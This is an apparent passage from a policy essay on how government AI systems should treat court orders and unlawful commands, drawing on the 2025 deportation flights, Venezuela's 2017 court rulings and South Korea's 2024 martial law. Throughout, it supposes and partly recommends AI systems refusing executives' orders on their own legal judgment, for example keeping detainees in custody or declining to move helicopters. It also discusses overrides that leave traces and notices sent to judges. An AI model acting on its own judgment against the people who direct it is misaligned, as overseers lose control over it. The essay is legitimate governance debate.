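The government appealed, and Boasberg's orders lasted 23 days, until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. J. G. G.* (2025) on 7 April. Five justices held that the detainees had sued in the wrong place and should have filed habeas petitions in Texas, where the government was holding them. The other four disagreed, but all nine agreed that the government must give people enough notice to go to court before it removes them under the act. The government had already conceded that they were entitled to judicial review.

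Boasberg held that his order had still bound the government on 15 March. He relied on *Walker v. City of Birmingham*, the decision on the Easter marchers. The exception for transparently invalid orders did not apply, because judges on two higher courts had split over whether he was the right judge to hear the case.

The ruling shows that the court-prediction rule is ambiguous. Suppose an AI had forecast the Supreme Court's decision perfectly on the Saturday evening. It would have handed the passengers over if its designers had told it to predict whether Boasberg's order would survive, but kept them on board if they had told it to predict whether a court would allow removals without notice, even though the correct answer to both questions was no. This is another reason to let an AI use forecasts only where no order applies.

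The own-judgment rule looks better here than in most of the earlier examples. An AI that understood the right to notice as the justices later did would have refused to load the planes on Saturday morning, before any judge was involved. An AI that followed court orders and otherwise carried on would have taken the five plaintiffs off and flown everyone else out. But the own-judgment AI would also have had to decide whether to accept the President's claim of an invasion, and a mistake could have led it to defy him on a matter of war.

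### Eighteen months of contempt proceedings

On 16 April 2025, Boasberg found probable cause to believe that the government had committed criminal contempt. The order accompanying his opinion in *J.G.G., et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al.* (Boasberg, 2025) gave the government a week either to explain how it would put things right, for example by taking back custody of the prisoners, or to name the officials who had decided to go ahead.

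A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit set the finding aside that summer. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the written order was too unclear for anyone to be guilty of contempt. Judge Neomi Rao objected that Boasberg was using the threat of prosecution to make the government comply with an order that no longer existed. In November the full court declined to reconsider. *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported the vote as 8–3. Several judges wrote that Boasberg could continue his inquiry.

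He did, and eight months after the flights the government named Noem as the official responsible. He then wanted two lawyers to testify: Drew Ensign, who had represented the government at the hearing, and Erez Reuveni, who had since left the department and filed a whistleblower complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be 'Abuse'*, Reuveni alleged that Bove had told government lawyers to ignore court rulings on these deportations. Bove denied it.

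The hearings never took place. The D.C. Circuit suspended them in December, and on 14 April 2026 a three-judge panel voted two to one to end the inquiry (*In re: Donald J. Trump*; Rao, Walker and Childs, 2026). Rao wrote for the majority that the order "said nothing about transferring custody", that the judge was intruding on high-level decisions about national security and diplomacy, and that he already had the name he had asked for. Childs dissented, arguing that a court may seek facts about contempt without being vindictive or wanting to interfere in the executive's decisions.

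The full D.C. Circuit's June order, *In re: Donald J. Trump* (2026), cancelled that ruling and granted a rehearing but kept the December suspension in force. The judges heard three hours of argument on 29 September and gave no sign of when they would rule, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). Brett Shumate, for the government, argued that investigating a crime is a prosecutor's job. He also said the department always advises its clients to comply with court orders and that the government had complied with this one. Judge Cornelia Pillard said the case was really about whether courts "are at the mercy of the executive".

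More than eighteen months after the flights, no court had punished anyone for them, and the judges still disagreed about whether Boasberg could ask who had known what. The contempt proceedings came too late to help the passengers.

### Counting disobedience

Measuring how often the executive disobeys court orders requires a count of all the orders issued and a definition of what it means to break one, which the events of one Saturday cannot provide. The Associated Press writes that the administration has shown an unprecedented willingness, "in case after case", to skirt or defy court orders. Just Security tracks cases in which judges have doubted the government's word or stopped presuming that officials acted properly. Both point to a serious loss of trust, but neither gives a rate of compliance.

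*J.G.G.* shows how much the definition matters, because a newspaper could defend any of three ways of counting it. Boasberg issued two restraining orders that day. The government obeyed the one about the five plaintiffs and, in his view, broke the one about the class, so a tally of orders would show compliance half the time. A tally of people would show five protected and about 137 removed. A tally of only the violations that survived appeal would show none, because the appeals court set aside the finding of probable cause.

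Nicholas Parrillo's 2018 study, the best-known work on the longer record, found that contempt penalties against federal agencies were rare. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, presidents had nevertheless complied with court orders and had not told the marshals to stop enforcing them. This suggests that they complied mainly for reasons other than fear of jail, such as professional habit, concern for their reputation or the expectation that other officials would object. Just Security similarly reports that federal courts have almost never punished executive officials for criminal contempt outside the courtroom.

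This history is reassuring about past governments but less so about a government run by AI. A software agent has no professional reputation to lose, and it will habitually obey courts only if someone builds it to. We therefore cannot predict from Parrillo's record how often an automated agency would comply.

Government AI could at least make compliance easier to measure. If each system logged every order it received, the deadline and what it did next, researchers could calculate a compliance rate and distinguish late compliance from refusal. People would still have to classify disputes about an order's scope.

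### If the system had stopped by itself

Courts depend on other people at almost every step of enforcing an order. A judge's order reaches an agency through the agency's own lawyers, and its staff carry it out. If the agency doesn't comply, the judge normally has to rely on the Justice Department's marshals. The Supreme Court has its own marshal and a police force of about 200, which is only large enough to guard a building. To punish criminal contempt, a judge normally has to ask the government to prosecute, but can appoint another lawyer if the government refuses. An official who sides with the court also risks dismissal, and the president can look for a replacement who won't side with it.

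If an AI built to obey court orders had instead been managing the transfers on 15 March, and had been able to hear the judge, it would have marked every member of the class at 6:45 as someone to keep in American custody. It could have let the planes land in Honduras, refused to release the custody files and told the crews to keep the doors shut, without having to turn the planes around. The Justice Department would not have had to rely on the agencies answering its emails.

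Noem could still have overruled the AI, but she would have had to do more than approve legal advice. Her department could have altered the AI, switched to another system or sent human staff to move the prisoners. Altering the AI would have left a trace in its records. Using human staff would have brought back people who might refuse, and who would have known that the AI had just stopped because of a court order. In reality, officials could continue by not intervening, and the court did not learn who had made the decision until November.

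The gain depends on who can see the traces, and the government would probably not disclose a change to its software. It refused to answer Boasberg's basic questions about the flights, such as when they took off and landed, even in private. It eventually invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could harm national security, although officials had already reposted a video that showed the planes, the guards and the inside of the prison.

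The records therefore need to go to the court automatically, before a dispute arises. Whenever someone tried to override a hold, the AI could send the judge a sealed notice that did not describe the operation. Congress would have to require these notices, and testers would have to confirm that an agency had not disabled them along with the hold.

### What obedience would have missed

An AI that obeyed every court order would still have let the planes take off, because the only order in force at 5:25 and 5:45 protected five people who were not on board. The lawyers had asked that morning whether the government would halt the removals until the hearing, and it had not answered. Designers could prevent this by having the AI postpone any irreversible action that is the subject of a scheduled emergency hearing. On 15 March, delaying the first plane by 80 minutes and the second by an hour would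 have kept both on the ground until the judge's spoken order. A detainee's lawyer could not trigger this delay alone, because a judge would have to schedule the hearing.

An agency could keep a court order from reaching the AI by running the transfers on a disconnected network, or it could avoid an order by keeping the plans secret so that nobody sues. The five plaintiffs got to court because their lawyers found out about a proclamation that the White House had not yet published, and there would have been no order if the lawyers had not found out until Sunday.

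The AI would also have to know whom an order covers. Boasberg's class left out people whom the government could deport under ordinary immigration law. A third plane took off at 7:36, eleven minutes after the written order, and the government says that everyone on it could be deported under that law. An AI would check this against the agency's files. An official who wanted to get round the order could change the legal ground recorded for each passenger, and the AI would allow the deportations in good faith. It should at least refuse to rely on changes made after the lawsuit began.

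Limits on what judges can order leave a larger gap. Boasberg's morning order protected five people but not the others on the same planes. Justice Sotomayor's dissent describes a guard who came to get one plaintiff and told him he had "just won the lottery". Three months later, *Trump v. CASA* restricted injunctions that protect people who have not sued. Judges can still certify a class, as Boasberg had done within hours of the morning order, but someone must sue on the group's behalf and a judge must agree that their claims belong together.

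The ruling that detainees must sue where the government holds them also lets an agency choose which court hears a case by choosing where to hold the detainee. The agency had gathered the Venezuelans in one Texas detention centre before the flights. An AI that assigns beds could choose the court for thousands of detainees without breaking any order. Congress could limit this advantage by letting a case continue in the court that covered the detainee's location before a sudden transfer.

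### Whether automatic obedience gives judges too much power

Forethought's researchers worry about losing a practical check on judges, and that check also affects what judges order. A judge who knows that officials may delay or refuse may choose a modest order they will probably accept over an ambitious one they might defy. If machines carried out every order at once, judges would lose that reason for restraint. *J.G.G.* gives the objection some support, because the Supreme Court later decided that the judge in that case should not have been hearing it.

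Officials already have a legal duty to obey court orders, but they sometimes evade it. If AI made evasion impossible, their legal duty would stay the same, but the balance of power would shift toward whoever can invoke it.

A better reply is that automation removes resistance from officials to a president's orders as well as a judge's. Today a president who wants to remove 137 people needs pilots, guards and clerks, and some of them may hesitate. If AI does their work and obeys the president without delay, while court orders still depend on the goodwill of officials, the executive has a far greater advantage than it does now. Making the AI obey courts too would bring the two back towards balance. That arrangement should be compared with an automated executive that courts cannot stop, because the old bureaucracy will no longer be there.

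Obeying a mistaken order to stop also does limited harm when higher courts act quickly. If the government had obeyed Boasberg, it would have kept the detainees in American custody for the 23 days until the Supreme Court ruled. The order let it keep holding them and deport anyone it could remove under ordinary law. The people it handed over spent about four months in a foreign prison. Some delays would do much more harm, for instance in a war, so an appeals court should be able to review such orders within hours.

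The reply is weaker for orders to act, because they could help a court take power, as Venezuela's supreme court did in 2017. If the AI automatically obeys only orders to stop, designers could have it forward each order to act to a named official and set a deadline. The official could still stall, much as officials do now, but everyone would know which official the court was waiting for.

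## Venezuela, 2017: a supreme court takes over the legislature's powers

In March 2017, judges of Venezuela's highest court issued two rulings in one week. They told President Nicolás Maduro to take whatever measures he thought necessary, and they claimed the powers of the elected legislature, the National Assembly, for themselves. Naming the official who must act on a court's order does not help when, as here, the official and the judges want the same thing.

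### How the governing party filled the court

*The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán, 2017) describes how the governing party gained control of this court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice. In 2004, under Hugo Chávez, the Assembly passed a law that enlarged the court from 20 judges to 32 and let the Assembly appoint judges by a simple majority if it failed to reach the usual two-thirds in four sessions. In 2010 the party lost its two-thirds majority in an election. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing Assembly appointed nine judges, at least five of whom had been legislators for the party.

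In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. The outgoing Assembly again acted before the new one was seated, appointing 13 judges by a simple majority. The seats were vacant because 13 judges had retired early, and two of them later said that all 13 had been pressured to leave. The tribunal then ruled that the new Assembly could not review the appointments, according to JURIST's *Venezuela high court bans national congress from investigating judicial appointments* (2016).

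Constitutional cases go to a chamber of seven judges. *Court-packing and democratic decay* (Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, 2023) identifies three of them as party loyalists appointed in 2015 and a fourth as a former legislator appointed in 2010. Those four were a majority, and all signed the first of the March 2017 rulings. The paper also cites research showing that after 2004 the tribunal stopped deciding cases against the executive's interests.

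### Rulings 155 and 156

Those rulings grew out of an election dispute in Amazonas State. A recording had circulated in which a state official seemed to discuss paying people to vote for the opposition. The tribunal suspended the election of four Amazonas legislators, three of them from the opposition, which cost the opposition its two-thirds majority. The Assembly swore the three in anyway. In September 2016 the Constitutional Chamber declared that everything the Assembly did would be void for as long as it remained in contempt.

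On 21 March 2017 the Assembly backed an appeal to the Organization of American States to help restore constitutional order. A legislator from the governing party challenged this the next day, and the judges decided the case on 27 March without taking evidence. In the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia's *Sentencia 155* (2017), they annulled the Assembly's decision and then opened a new proceeding on their own initiative, in which they ordered Maduro to take the civil, economic, military and criminal measures he considered necessary and to review laws including the criminal code and the code of military justice. They added that immunity did not cover legislators' actions while the Assembly was in contempt.

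The court then issued Ruling 156 on 29 March, in a case that lasted one day. A state oil company had asked whether it needed the Assembly's approval for joint ventures, and the judges said it did not. They added that, while the Assembly remained in contempt, "parliamentary powers shall be exercised directly" by their own chamber or a body of its choice, as translated in DW's *Venezuela's congress decries 'coup'* (2017).

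*Argumentos sobre las sentencias del TSJ referidas a los actos inconstitucionales* (2017), a defence of the rulings, argued that the Assembly had disabled itself by disobeying the tribunal, and that the state could not come to a halt as a result. This argument is uncomfortably close to the case for obeying the courts in Little Rock. The Assembly had defied a court order, as Faubus's supporters wanted to, and under the reasoning of *Walker v. City of Birmingham* it should have obeyed the order first and challenged it afterwards. The important difference between the two countries is how the judges were appointed, which an AI cannot learn from the text of an order.

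### What the judges took back

On 31 March the attorney general, Luisa Ortega, ended a speech on her office's annual report by calling the rulings "a rupture of the constitutional order", according to Fox News' *Venezuela's top prosecutor breaks with government, protests escalate* (2017). She had been a key ally of the government until then. The human rights commission of the Organization of American States (IACHR, 2017) condemned a "usurpation of legislative functions", and most governments in the Americas also objected. I-CONnect's *Venezuela's Recent Constitutional Crisis* treats the foreign reaction as predictable and Ortega's as the surprise.

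Maduro said he had known nothing about the rulings and called a meeting of his Defence Council that night. On 1 April the judges issued two "clarifications" that withdrew the passages on military justice and immunity, along with the court's claim to exercise the Assembly's powers. Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán see this as further proof that the executive controlled the court, because the judges changed their rulings when the president's council asked them to.

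The retreat was also partial, because dozens of earlier rulings against the Assembly stayed in force. In July the judges cited ruling 156 when they let the executive create a joint venture without the Assembly's approval. On 5 August a new Constituent Assembly dismissed Ortega. It had no legal power to do so, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ Position Paper on the Dismissal of the Attorney General of Venezuela* (2017).

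Forethought's researchers expected an army to withhold support from a court that claimed such powers, which seems right if the court is acting alone. But the Venezuelan judges were acting for the president, who commanded the army, and the army did not intervene when opposition leaders called on soldiers to do so.

### What state AI would have done

If AI had been running Venezuela's ministries, its official gazette and the Assembly's building under a rule to follow court orders, it would have done much of the harm before March 2017. The court's 2016 rulings were mostly prohibitions, which the AI would have obeyed at once, even if its designers had told it to be cautious about orders to take action. It would have kept the three legislators out of the building and refused to publish any law the Assembly passed.

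Caution about court orders to act would not have helped much in March either. The AI would have forwarded ruling 155 to the official named in it, Maduro, who had publicly praised the ruling as historic. Ruling 156 was a declaration that did not order the government to do anything, so this caution would not have applied to it. If the designers had told the AI to respect declarations, from that night on it would have accepted laws made by seven judges.

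The Venezuelan constitutional lawyer Brewer-Carías (2018) argues that the judges had no right to revise their own judgments on their own initiative, as they did in the clarifications. An AI that strictly checked whether each order was procedurally valid might therefore have rejected the clarifications and kept enforcing the original rulings.

The tribunal had sided with the executive for more than a decade. Under the court-prediction rule, an AI that forecast accurately would have expected the judges to let Maduro do almost anything, and it would have acted on that forecast without waiting for a lawsuit or a ruling.

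Under the executive-reading rule, the AI would have followed Maduro's lawyers, who worked in a different office from Attorney General Ortega's. Her objection would not have changed what the AI did until Maduro gave way.

The own-judgment rule works best on ruling 156. Venezuela's constitution gives lawmaking to the Assembly, and a competent model would probably have seen that no clause gives that power to judges. The 2016 dispute would have been much harder, because an honest court might suspend legislators over alleged vote-buying. An AI that accepted that suspension would have spent more than a year helping to disable the Assembly before the violation became obvious. Maduro's government would also have chosen the model.

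### El Salvador's quieter route

The Venezuelan judges provoked a reaction partly because they stated their claim openly. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's allies got further by taking steps that each looked valid. In February 2021 his party won 56 of the 84 seats in the legislature, exactly the two-thirds needed to appoint and remove senior judges. On its first day, 1 May, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, who had blocked some of Bukele's pandemic measures. It appointed replacements that night.

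The legislators had the votes to dismiss the judges, but the constitution allows such a dismissal only for causes already set out in law, and the legislators gave the judges no hearing. In September the new judges ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, which their predecessors had read the constitution as forbidding. Bukele won the 2024 election with about 85 per cent of the vote, and in 2025 the legislature abolished the limit on re-election.

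In El Salvador, on 1 May 2021, the legislature voted to dismiss five judges, who ruled that evening that their dismissal was unconstitutional. An AI that controlled the courthouse doors and had to follow court orders would first have had to decide whether those five were still the court.

By September the replacements were the only judges sitting, and an AI that registered candidates and followed court orders would have put Bukele on the ballot. An AI that followed its own judgment might have refused, keeping a very popular president off the ballot without the support of any court, legislature or ministry. Many Salvadorans would have called that refusal a coup.

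### A smaller target than an army

If AI soldiers obey a court, someone plotting a coup needs to win over a majority of the judges instead of an army. In Venezuela's Constitutional Chamber, that majority is four people. The court-order rule still makes a coup harder where judges have secure posts and no single party can quickly fill a majority of the seats. Where a party can do so, capturing the court may be easier than winning over an army.

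Elected leaders already do more damage to democracies than generals do. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri cite one study that attributes 70 per cent of episodes of democratic decline between 1994 and 2017 to elected leaders who gradually undermined institutions, and another that counted twice as many takeovers by elected executives as coups between 1973 and 2018. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri also name six countries where court-packing recently played a major part in such a decline: Ecuador, Bolivia, Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela. These figures measure attacks on democracy, not the share of the world's courts that governments have captured.

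Governments can weaken or take control of courts in several ways without using the military. Kosar and Sipulova (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, distinguish between adding judges, removing them, and replacing them. Venezuela's government added judges in 2004 and replaced judges in 2015. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, notes that governments also take certain kinds of cases away from courts and change the rules for appointing judges.

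IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, finds that attacks on courts have increased as courts decide more of the disputes that matter to elected leaders. Under the court-order rule, judges could direct large numbers of government AI systems. Controlling those judges would be far more useful to a plotter than controlling any judges is today, so the rule would give leaders a new reason to capture the court.

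### Four ways to guard against a captured court

Designers could tell the AI to obey only when several courts agree. Suppose a president has a 30 per cent chance of capturing each of three courts, independently of the others. He would capture all three less than 3 per cent of the time, but he would capture at least one about 66 per cent of the time, and if all three must agree, one is enough to block any order against him. If two of the three were enough, he would control the outcome about 22 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on the 30 per cent for a single court.

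The attempts would rarely be independent anyway, because the same legislature often appoints the judges of every high court. Disagreement between courts can also favour whoever is in power. In 2003 and 2004, two chambers of Venezuela's tribunal disagreed over the rules for a referendum on removing Chávez, and an AI that waited for them to agree would have helped him stay in office. Somebody would have to decide which courts count, since a government can create a new one and fill it with allies.

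Panels of judges chosen at random, which *Law-Following AI* suggests for a different purpose, work well while most judges are honest. If a president controls 10 per cent of the judges in a large pool, he will have a majority on a three-judge panel about 3 per cent of the time; if he controls 80 per cent, that rises to about 90 per cent. A large pool does not guarantee protection, because governments can remove many of the judges in it. Most Venezuelan judges held provisional posts, which made them easy to remove, and in August 2021 El Salvador's legislature passed a law that forced out about a third of the country's judges on grounds of age or length of service. Someone must also keep the list of eligible judges and certify that the draw was fair.

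A more targeted safeguard is for the AI to refuse any order that enlarges the court's own power. Under this rule, the AI would have refused ruling 156, but not ruling 155, which enlarged the president's power, or El Salvador's re-election ruling, which gave the judges no new power. The AI could also refuse legitimate rulings. *Marbury* and *Cooper* both strengthened the American courts, and few lawyers would now want officials to ignore them. To tell whether a ruling enlarges the court's power or correctly reads powers the court already had, the AI would have to interpret the constitution for itself.

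The last proposal is conditional deference, under which the AI obeys courts only while they are independent. A good argument for it is that *Law-Following AI* counts interpretation by an independent judiciary among the things that make law a legitimate constraint on AI. But someone has to decide when a court is no longer independent. If the AI decides, it is relying on its own judgment again. If the executive decides, a president can free himself from any court by calling it corrupt. The legislature may be the body that captured the court, as it was in El Salvador, and another court may have been captured too. Any body chosen to certify a court's independence would need its own independence certified by someone else.

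A foreign body might do better, since the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights condemned the Venezuelan rulings within days. But few governments would let foreigners decide when their army obeys their judges. European courts have assessed the independence of another country's judges when less was at stake, but slowly and cautiously. In 2018 the European Union's Court of Justice held that a court could refuse to send a suspect to Poland over doubts about the independence of Polish judges, but only if it found a real risk to that suspect's own trial. Four months later, an Irish judge applied the test, found serious problems with the Polish courts, and still sent the man back.

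Counting a president's appointments to a court can't settle the question, as Argentina shows. In 1990 President Carlos Menem enlarged the supreme court from five judges to nine to get his economic reforms through, and the new majority supported him in almost every important case. But in 1999 his allies asked the court to let him run for a third consecutive term, and it refused. According to Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, the chief justice resisted heavy pressure because he could find no legal argument for a third term. An AI that had stopped deferring to the court in 1990 would have ignored its most important ruling against Menem.

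Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri distinguish packing a court to pass policies from packing it to end democracy, and they admit that the two are hard to tell apart until afterwards. They also ask who would decide which judges are committed to democracy, and by what criteria. Anyone designing conditional deference for government AI would have to answer the same questions.

### Looking only for gross signs

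Defenders of conditional deference can reply that the AI only needs to notice a few gross signs, not judge every legal question or measure independence precisely. Anyone can check these signs against public records: whether most of a court's judges lost their posts within a short time, whether an outgoing legislature replaced them after losing an election, and whether the court has given an elected body's powers to itself or to the president. Venezuela and El Salvador each showed at least one of these signs, and a citizen could have learned of it from a newspaper. As with Raz's clear mistakes, an AI can spot such signs without deciding the judges' cases again.

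This reply greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to write the list, and a government that knows what is on it can work around it by replacing one judge a year. Capture is also rare enough that most alarms could be false. Suppose politicians control 10 of every 1,000 courts, and a test catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Testing 1,000 courts would raise about 29 alarms, of which about 20 would be false.

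An alarm should therefore change the AI's behavior as little as possible. The AI could keep obeying every injunction against the executive, whatever the test showed, because a president who had captured the judges would have little reason to want them to restrain him. This would have preserved the Argentine ruling, and it would stop a president from escaping an injunction by accusing the judges. After an alarm, the only rulings the AI would not obey automatically are those that remove legislators, transfer their powers or extend a president's time in office. It would refer those rulings to people outside the executive.

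Honest courts sometimes need to unseat a legislator who won by fraud, and during such a pause that legislator would keep voting. The pause works only if someone has the standing and the freedom to object. Ortega had both on 31 March 2017, and the government's allies removed her four months later.

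## South Korea, December 2024: refusal before any court had ruled

Soldiers and police officers in South Korea had to decide what to do before any judge had looked at their orders, whereas people in Venezuela objected after the judges had ruled. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and lifted it six hours later. The Constitutional Court did not rule until the following April on whether he had the right to declare it.

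### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law to meet a military threat or to keep public order with troops. According to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*, the cabinet must review the declaration, the president must notify the National Assembly, and he must lift martial law if a majority of its members ask him to. During martial law, a general appointed by the president has authority over all administrative and judicial matters.

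Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:23 p.m., according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. He blamed "anti-state forces" and accused the opposition, which had a majority in the Assembly, of paralysing the government. No president had declared martial law since 1980, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that several people at the cabinet meeting beforehand later testified that Yoon had told them his decision instead of asking for their views.

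By 10:40 p.m. the opposition had called an emergency session of the Assembly, and the leader of Yoon's own party joined the call to end martial law. Korea Pro's *Timeline* records that a decree banning "all political activities", including the Assembly's, took effect at 11 p.m. General Park An-su, the army chief of staff, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, issued the decree and asked the national police chief to close the Assembly. The police stopped everyone, including legislators, from entering.

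Some legislators climbed the walls to get into the National Assembly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes heavily armed troops around the building, supported by helicopters and armoured vehicles, and people inside setting off fire extinguishers to hold the soldiers back. The Korea Times (2024) reports that soldiers smashed a window and got in at 12:24 a.m., while legislators' aides piled chairs in the hallways. At 1:02, all 190 legislators present, out of 300, voted to end martial law. The troops started to leave over the next hour, although Yoon did not accept the vote until 4:27.

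### Who obeyed and who held back

Forethought says South Korean commanders who refused orders probably prevented something worse. But on 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced five of the most senior commanders, all generals, to between nine and 18 years in prison, according to the Korean news report *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026).

Yeo In-hyung, who ran military counterintelligence, received the longest sentence. He had written a memo listing 14 prominent people to arrest. Lee Jin-woo, head of the capital's defence command, had written a plan the day before to close the Assembly with a counter-terrorism unit. The court found that Yoon told Lee to have legislators carried out of the chamber one by one, and that Lee passed the order down. Kwak Jong-keun, head of the special forces, played the leading role in trying to stop the vote, but he got the shortest sentence because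 he had cooperated with investigators from the start.

Some of these generals obeyed while limiting the harm. Park forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds, and Lee told his troops to go unarmed. The judges counted this in the generals' favour, but they credited the lack of direct force by Lee's troops mainly to the commanders and soldiers at the scene, who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, and to the citizens who had resisted.

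*'계엄 가담' 김현태 징역 12년 선고* (윤, 2026) reports sentences of 12 years for a colonel and 10 years for a brigadier general who led troops in the blockade of the Assembly. Another officer, Jung Sung-woo of the counterintelligence command, asked its legal office to review his orders and objected to his superiors several times. He told the troops he had sent out not to enter any buildings, and later recalled them. *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동' 고급 장교 8명, 1심서 전원 무죄* (최, 2026) reports that the district court acquitted him and seven other officers on 30 October 2026.

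The reasons for the other acquittals show how little a subordinate may know. One brigade commander sent troops to the election commission with orders to guard its servers from removal. The court thought he might have believed this urgent order was lawful. Another had set out before the decree appeared. Prosecutors objected that an officer's knowledge should be judged over the whole mission, because he may learn halfway through that he is helping to do something illegal.

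Yoon denies ordering anyone to remove legislators. In his closing statement on appeal, which 최 (2026) summarised in *윤석열, 2심 최후진술서 "친위쿠데타 아냐…내란죄 될 수 없다"*, he argued that he had sent troops to keep order and prevent accidents. Citing phone records, he said that Kwak had told his men at 12:24 to drag out legislators, seven minutes before Yoon called him. Yoon suggested that the defence minister had given Kwak an order about removing special forces personnel, and that Kwak had turned it into a presidential order about legislators. The appeal judges have not yet ruled.

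### Rulings that came months later

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months after the vote, and the criminal cases were still running two years after it, when 홍 (2026) reviewed them in *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*.

| Date | Court and decision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Constitutional Court removes Yoon because the martial law decree lacked legal grounds and he had not followed the required procedures | Final |
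| February 2026 | The district court sentences Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection | Both sides appealed, prosecutors are asking for the death penalty, and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027 |
| 9 July 2026 | The Supreme Court upholds seven years for denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Final |
| 21 September 2026 | The district court convicts the five generals | Prosecutors said they would consider an appeal |
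| 30 October 2026 | The district court acquits eight officers | Prosecutors said they would consider an appeal |
| 19 November 2026 | The Supreme Court overturns the 15-year sentence of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo | Back before the Seoul High Court |
| 4 December 2026 | The Seoul High Court cuts Yoon's sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang from 30 years to 23 | Could still go to the Supreme Court |

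In Han's case, the Supreme Court found for the first time that the declaration amounted to insurrection. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026), the justices did not find Han guilty for helping, before the declaration, to summon ministers to a meeting that would look like a formal deliberation. But they found that he took part in the insurrection after the declaration, when he pressed ministers to sign off on the decree and discussed cutting off electricity and water to news organisations.

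These rulings all came too late to guide anyone that night. An AI that followed orders until a court told it to stop would have flown the helicopters, closed the gates and sent soldiers into the chamber. The Assembly finished its vote only 38 minutes after soldiers broke in, and the AI would have worked faster than those soldiers, who were reluctant and had to climb over chairs.

A strict court-order rule would also not have covered the Assembly's vote, which ended the crisis. An AI following that rule might have kept the gates closed for more than three hours after the vote, until Yoon accepted it. Designers should therefore extend the rule to every decision that the constitution makes binding on the executive, whether it comes from a judge or a legislature. Under martial law, the commander also takes over judicial matters, so a president could tell the AI that the general now has the courts'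 authority.

Under the executive-reading rule, the AI would have followed Yoon's lawyers, with the same result. The court-prediction rule looks better, because a good forecaster would probably have expected judges to condemn soldiers who stopped a legislature from voting. The order to guard the servers would have been harder to predict. Even after a full trial, judges convicted some of the officers who had sent out troops that night and acquitted others.

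### When a soldier must refuse

A soldier who is given an order can't wait two years for a court to rule either, so military law gives him a test to apply on the spot. Ghiotto's *(Un)Lawful Orders* sets out the American version. A soldier on trial can argue that he was following orders, but the defence fails if he knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known, as with a manifestly unlawful order.

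The duty to disobey is narrow. In a 1995 case that Ghiotto quotes, a military appeals court limited it to orders that require a crime and are so far beyond the commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt". Courts presume that any other order is lawful, and a subordinate who refuses does so "at his own peril". One serviceman refused an anthrax vaccination because he thought the order was illegal. The courts disagreed, and he lost his rank, spent 30 days in confinement and received a bad-conduct discharge. In a 1969 case, a soldier got 18 months' hard labour for disobedience.

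These rules push a doubtful soldier towards obedience, even when he believes an order is probably unlawful. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an order is unlawful, but it is not obviously so. If he obeys, he can probably cite the order as a defence, even if it turns out to be illegal. If he refuses, there is by his own estimate a 30 per cent chance that he has disobeyed a lawful order, for which he could go to prison.

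A president can make far more orders doubtful by giving them what Ghiotto calls a "gloss of legality". He might invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the military at home, and attach an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel. Officers would then have to overcome a legal argument that most of them have no training to assess. Ghiotto fears this could make the military "the vanguard of a presidential coup".

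Punishment cannot push an AI towards obedience in this way, but it also cannot deter an AI from refusing lawful orders on a whim, as it deters soldiers. The AI's designers have to decide directly how certain it must be that an order is unlawful before it refuses.

### An AI that may decline but not attack

Jung's conduct suggests a design that combines parts of the court-order rule and the own-judgment rule. The AI normally carries out its instructions and obeys court orders. If an order is obviously unlawful, it may decline on its own reading of the law, without waiting for a judge. But it may not use that reading to justify defying a court or taking forceful action of its own.

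In Seoul, an AI with this design could have left the helicopters on the ground and refused to send soldiers into the chamber. It could not have used the soldiers to arrest Yoon, even if it was sure that he was breaking the law. It would have immediately obeyed a judge's order to withdraw from the Assembly. If a judge had ordered it to remove the legislators, it would have passed the order to a named human official, as it would with other court orders to act, and neither carried it out nor obstructed it.

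The difference between declining and acting matters because the AI will sometimes be wrong. If it wrongly refuses to clear a building, the government can send human police. If it wrongly concludes that the president is staging a coup and arrests him, the AI has carried out a coup. The limit also protects against a plotter who is good at persuading machines, since he might trick the AI into refusing orders but not into attacking the government for him.

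"Declining" still needs a definition, because doing nothing can also harm people. An AI that abandons a helicopter in flight kills everyone on board. If it controls the Assembly's gates, leaving them as they are could keep legislators locked out. Declining should instead mean returning to whatever the AI was doing before the unlawful order, as soon as it can do so safely. It would land the helicopter and reopen the gates to anyone who had been allowed to use them that afternoon.

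The AI would also have to keep checking its orders. A request at nine in the evening to summon ministers to a meeting would have looked routine, unlike a request for their signatures after the decree. Prosecutors wanted the Korean courts to judge the officers on their conduct throughout the mission for a similar reason. An AI can reconsider every few seconds without embarrassment.

### When every copy refuses

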